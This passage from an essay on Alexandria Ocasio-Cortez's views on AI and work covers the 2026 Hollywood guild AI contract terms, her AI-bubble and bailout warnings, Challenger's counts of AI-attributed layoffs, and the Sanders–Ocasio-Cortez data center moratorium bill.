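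A second gap concerned synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look human but resemble no identifiable person. Producers had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any". The law firm DLA Piper (2023) called this a key area that the contract had not addressed. The gap also created a perverse incentive for studios to use synthetic performers, because a studio would have to pay an actor wages for using a copy of them but might avoid wages entirely with an invented character.

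### The 2026 contracts

Both unions negotiated again in 2026, this time without a strike, and signed four-year contracts. The writers kept their 2023 protections and added one. According to the WGA's summary of the deal, a company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can then ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers. Payment is not guaranteed. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI, but 90 percent of voting members approved the contract.

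The actors got more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes:

- Replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan, now carry the same protections as scanned ones.
- For films and shows that begin shooting from July 2027, producers need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica.
- During a strike, producers cannot use a replica that requires the actor's consent if the actor could refuse to work.
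- Producers say they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", including over a digital replica.

The last of these partly closes the gap from 2023, since a studio can no longer justify using an invented performer by citing something a paid replica could also do. But the contract does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, so arbitrators may have to define it. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argued that both the uncertainty and a process he expected to take about a month would deter studios.

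TheWrap also described an idea that did not make it into the contract, the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A production using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what it would have paid a union actor. This was a robot tax for one industry, and it avoided a difficulty with Gates's version because a union pay scale sets a wage for each role, even one that no one has ever played. Studio sources told TheWrap that the tax was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. But that was also a reason to settle it then, since a tax is easiest to agree on before anyone depends on the untaxed machine.

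### Paid and unpaid creativity

In 2019 Ocasio-Cortez had looked forward to creativity that did not depend on a wage, while the strikers wanted to keep being paid for their creative work. The two positions are compatible as far as income goes, because her hopes were conditional on the country sharing the wealth from automation, which it had not done by 2023. Screenwriters' health insurance also depends on their earnings, so a writer who loses a couple of assignments to a machine could lose coverage as well. By the WGA's figures, a writer had to earn $46,759 a year to qualify for the union health plan as of July 2025, and will need $53,773 from July 2027.

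But the strikers asked for more than an income. John Rogers, co-chair of the western guild's AI committee, told the guild magazine Written By that the guild's contract had long contained "concepts of authorship, credit, and payment" for reuse. A writer with a generous basic income would still want credit for a script, and Nelson would still have reason to object to a double saying things she had never said. Besides free time, making a television series takes a crew, a budget and somewhere to show it.

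The writers' staffing demand is the hardest to reconcile with excitement about automation. They had asked for at least six writers in the rooms that develop a series before a studio orders it, regardless of how many the showrunner wanted. A similar rule for toll roads would keep toll collectors in their jobs. The guild defended the demand partly as a form of training, since writers who stay on through production learn how to run a show. That is a reasonable argument for some minimum, but it does not show that the number should be six. Ocasio-Cortez endorsed the strike as a whole and never said how this demand fit with her remarks in Austin.

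The replica terms come close to what she had hoped for in 2019. An actor whose replica does three days of work is paid for those days and has them free. This works because the replica copies a particular person, who can refuse. A toll collector has nothing to license, because a toll machine doesn't copy anyone. Since the studio saves nothing on the actor's wages, it has reason to use a replica only when doing so saves on something else, such as travel or a reshoot.

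Her picket-line speech also assumed that production stops when workers strike, which automation could change. She told the strikers that if executives leave their jobs, life goes on, but "if we leave the job, everything comes to a halt". That was true in July 2023, when film and television production had largely stopped, but it will remain true only as long as studios cannot film without actors. The 2026 ban on using replicas during strikes is therefore important, though it is only a few lines long. It does not mention synthetic performers, and a strike would put much less pressure on a studio that could make a convincing film with them.

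## AI layoffs, the data center moratorium and the AI bubble, 2025 to 2026

By late 2025 Ocasio-Cortez was warning that AI could lead to job losses even if it never became able to do those jobs. On November 18, 2025, the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing officially about chatbots, according to the committee Democrats' *Innovation with Integrity* (2025). She used the hearing to describe an AI bubble, in which investment in AI exceeds what it will earn and a crash could damage the wider economy. She feared that exposure to that investment "has reached broad levels, potentially, of the American economy", as quoted in Briefly's *AOC warns we may be in a 'massive' AI bubble*. She saw a risk of "2008-style threats to economic stability", depending on the extent of the exposure.

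"Should this bubble pop, we should not be entertaining a bailout," Ocasio-Cortez said. According to Common Dreams, she objected because ordinary Americans were being refused health care and food assistance. Quartz called her the first prominent Democrat to oppose a bailout publicly. A bailout was plausible because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reportedly discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories with the Trump administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House the same day to object to any such support.

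On November 12, 2026, Raw America (2026) presented the year-old remark as news, posting that she was "already coming out against a bailout". The post quoted her in almost exactly the words of the 2025 hearing, and more than 4,000 people liked it. The issue was current, since House progressives had urged Congress two weeks earlier to reject bailouts for AI companies, as reported in Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* (2026).

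### How a crash could reach other workers

An AI crash could hurt workers even at a furniture factory that uses no AI. Scherer points out in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that eight technology companies with heavy AI investments make up nearly 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the share index that many retirement accounts follow. If those shares collapse, people close to retirement put off buying furniture. The big technology companies also planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. If they stop spending, electricians and equipment makers lose orders and have less to spend too.

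Debt could do more damage than either. Much of the construction is paid for with borrowed money, increasingly from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system with little regulation. If a fund loses heavily on data centers, it has less to lend to other businesses. The furniture factory may then be unable to renew a loan it has always repaid, and its workers would lose their jobs because of AI even though it had not automated their work.

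Scherer adds that a crash is possible even if AI transforms the economy. Many of the loans fall due within a few years, so AI could cause a crash just by making money more slowly than lenders expected. No crash had occurred by early December 2026.

Her case against a bailout is stronger than the comparison with 2008 suggests, because the companies failing then were banks, and their collapse cut off credit for everyone else. If an AI developer fails, another company can buy its data centers and keep them running. Whether to rescue the lenders would be a harder decision, and her reported remarks covered only the AI corporations. Refusing a bailout would do nothing for the furniture workers. Her old job guarantee would do more for them, since it was meant to expand in a recession.

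### The 54,000 layoffs

At a press conference with Senator Bernie Sanders on March 25, 2026, Ocasio-Cortez said, "Last year alone, AI was responsible for over 54,000 layoffs nationwide" (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, The Guardian).

The number almost certainly comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that the firm counted 54,694 cuts attributed to AI through November 2025, under 5 percent of all cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) put the full-year figure at 54,836.

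Challenger's count can't establish that AI was "responsible" for the layoffs, because it records the reasons employers give. A company that overhired during the pandemic may blame AI for layoffs rather than admit its mistake, a practice known as "AI-washing". The count can also be too low, since a firm that stops hiring graduates because software does their work has no layoffs to announce. Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

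Employers blamed AI for layoffs far more often in 2026. The table gives Challenger's figures as reported by BenefitsPRO, Human Resources Director, CME Group (2026) and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 5 percent |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40 percent |
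| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 24 percent |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28 percent |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21 percent |

The monthly numbers vary widely. August, September and October together account for fewer than 9,000 cuts, so a few large announcements can determine whether a month's total is high or low. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, saw something new in November, when the companies citing AI included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", as quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Yet total announced cuts were down 41 percent on the year, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

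Even 142,393 jobs is less than one in a thousand in a country with roughly 160 million. The Associated Press reported that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4 percent (*US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that mass replacement of workers was not visible in the data. CFi.CN mentions research that also found no sign of mass replacement but did find larger effects on people early in their careers. These figures suggest that there has been no mass displacement so far, though they don't rule out a narrower problem for new graduates.

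Labor's share of income fits her argument better than a count of layoffs because it measures who gets the gains. International Business Times (December 2026) reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* that employee pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Labor's share can fall while nearly everyone keeps a job, if profits grow faster than wages, and that was the complaint she made in Austin in 2019. The figure does not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as weaker unions or higher profit margins.

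### What the moratorium would require

Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders had called the press conference to announce a moratorium on building and expanding data centers, the large computing facilities that train and run AI. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in the Senate that day. Ocasio-Cortez's House companion bill, H.R. 9442, followed on June 24 with the same labor conditions. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors, all Democrats: André Carson, Steve Cohen, Jesús García, Dan Goldman, Adelita Grijalva, Jim McGovern, Terri Sewell, Rashida Tlaib and Bonnie Watson Coleman.

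Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end the moratorium. Several conditions concern safety, electricity bills, the environment and local consent. Those on labor are:

- policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence";
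- a guarantee that the wealth AI companies generate is "shared with the people of the United States";
- union jobs at any data center built or upgraded afterward, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set terms for a whole construction site.

The wealth condition briefly restates her 2019 argument. The displacement condition nearly reverses it, since in Austin she wanted people to be able to welcome the end of a toll collector's job. Read literally, the condition calls for a law that would keep the collector in that job. Read more loosely, it would allow Congress to retrain or re-employ people, which fits her earlier views better. The bill leaves the choice to Congress and specifies no tax, job guarantee or basic income.

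The Secretary of Energy would also publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, including its wages and benefits and how many temporary and permanent jobs it created. The secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the information. The reports would show whether developers had kept their promises of local employment, but they would not count workers elsewhere who lost their jobs to software running in the data center, such as an insurer's claims staff.

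The U.S. House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees. In March, Daly (2026) judged in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that the bill was unlikely to advance and that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. The politics have since shifted somewhat. In *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, an article for The Nation, Cohen (2026) cites a poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data center construction and describes a competing resolution from Representative Ro Khanna of California.

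After Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, McGovern and other members urged passage of the moratorium bill on November 17, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor. But if the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who wants more data centers, could also veto it.

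### Whether stopping construction would protect jobs

A moratorium would leave every existing data center running. Companies could keep replacing staff with the AI they already have, and better software would allow the same data centers to handle more work. A shortage of computing power would raise the price of AI, which should slow its spread, but the customers willing to pay the most might well be companies using it to save on salaries. The bill would not stop American firms from buying AI services that run abroad.

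The sponsors can answer that delay is only part of the purpose. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in planned construction would need a law from Congress, which would give them a reason to accept terms they now lobby against. That leverage is real but less secure than the list of conditions suggests, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without imposing the conditions.

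Using the moratorium as leverage would hurt construction workers first. Under the bill, building may not "commence or proceed", so projects already under way would stop. The bill offers the electricians on those sites no replacement income, whereas the Green New Deal resolution had promised wage and benefit parity to workers affected by its transition. The union-job condition would help them only once building resumed. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes a split between construction unions and white-collar workers, and suggests that the unions building data centers could themselves demand job protection and a share of profits from AI companies. The Hollywood unions had won some of their limits on AI that way, by bargaining with employers who needed them.

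The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and "slow critical services", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The group has an interest in opposing the bill, but its complaint has some basis because the bill's definition includes any facility above 20 megawatts with densely powered or liquid-cooled equipment, whether or not it runs AI.

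The loudest objection to the moratorium was about competition with China. Fox News (2026) reported that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called it "China First". The sponsors' response is to ban exports of American AI computing hardware to countries without comparable protections. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that this would end a race to be first to "eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs". The ban would put pressure on countries that depend on American chips, but it would have the least effect on China, which already faces American chip controls and is developing its own chips. The bill also cites two AI company leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in support of a pause, but both said they would want other countries to slow down too. Their statements support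 an international agreement better than a halt by the United States alone.

At the press conference, Ocasio-Cortez described milder conditions for resuming construction than those in her bill. She said "we can continue to develop and explore this technology" once companies were supplying their own energy, paying for infrastructure and no longer operating at the public's expense, but she did not mention jobs among these conditions.

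### Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders on what AI can do

A report from Sanders's office warned that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. Scherer found that the report's key source was ChatGPT, which Sanders's staff had asked to assess job descriptions, so the number deserves little weight. Sanders also proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies, a more specific plan for sharing ownership than Ocasio-Cortez has offered.

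The technology critic Paris Marx thinks Ocasio-Cortez understands AI better than Sanders does. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, Marx (2026) accused Sanders of repeating the industry's exaggerations and praised Ocasio-Cortez for listening to experts and victims, citing her warnings about the AI bubble and chatbots and her work on deepfakes. The two do differ in emphasis, but Marx overstates the difference. The findings in Ocasio-Cortez's own bill quote Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent.

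Six days after Marx's article appeared, Ocasio-Cortez told the Energy and Commerce Committee that "millions of people stand to lose their jobs", and asked, "What is the plan?" Her office's *If Anyone Wants to Live Right Next to One of These* (2026) gives her remarks in full. She presented the job losses as the reason productivity was rising. That is possible, but a firm whose staff get more done can also expand or, as she had hoped in 2019, shorten the working week.

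Marx's description of chatbots has not held up. He called "autocomplete on steroids" a good way to understand them, and wrote that they search their data for the parts that best match a query. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). Nobody had written such a proof before, so the data contained none to match.

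He was on firmer ground about the economic payoff. Scherer makes a similar case, citing a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down by 19 percent. Newer evidence has overtaken that result: He and colleagues (July 2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers whose output of proposed code changes doubled, with no rise in the share later reversed. But more code does not mean equally more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan (September 2026) in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

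Leigh Phillips argued against dismissing AI's dangers as hype in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk.* (September 2026). AI can be both overhyped and dangerous, and Ocasio-Cortez's warnings about a bubble and about layoffs are also compatible, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

Her statements about extreme risks are harder to reconcile. In March and again in June, she spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". She used the phrase, which can suggest human extinction, just after listing the harms of government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills. In the June announcement, her office also replaced the March version's reference to "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability", though the bill kept the original words.

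In September the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen summarized her as believing that fear of evil AI robots distracts from the industry's dangerous speculation and corruption (Grasaas-Stavenes, 2026, *Langer ut mot KI-gambling*). This summary is consistent with her bubble warning and her remark in March that "the story of AI is a story of corruption". The day after that remark, she wrote that politicians, "especially Dems", should pledge not to take AI money, because the companies were buying influence before the midterms. But the summary is inconsistent with her bill, which cites Hinton's estimate as a reason to act. She may have meant to use the industry's own warnings against it, but a reader of the bill would reasonably assume that she took them seriously.

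### Casar's tax and jobs bill

Representative Greg Casar's bill is the closest thing in Congress to the kind of plan she asked for. It combines two ideas she had raised separately by 2019, a tax on automation and public jobs. The bill's new jobs agency would make grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools. A company that used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself. The announcement from Casar's office names Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs as his partners and lists two large public-sector unions among the supporters. Ocasio-Cortez is not among the listed supporters, and the bill's resemblance to her ideas does not show that she backs it.

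Casar's approach has the advantage of not depending on whether Marx or Sanders is right. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in the announcement that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about replacing millions of jobs, and will fund a response if it is right. Such a law could also meet part of the moratorium's conditions on wealth and displacement.

It would work less well in the crash Ocasio-Cortez described in 2025. The tax rate rises with unemployment, whatever the cause, but in a crash the AI companies' sales would probably shrink just as more people needed the jobs. Congress would have to borrow to hire the furniture workers, or make them wait until the AI companies recovered.
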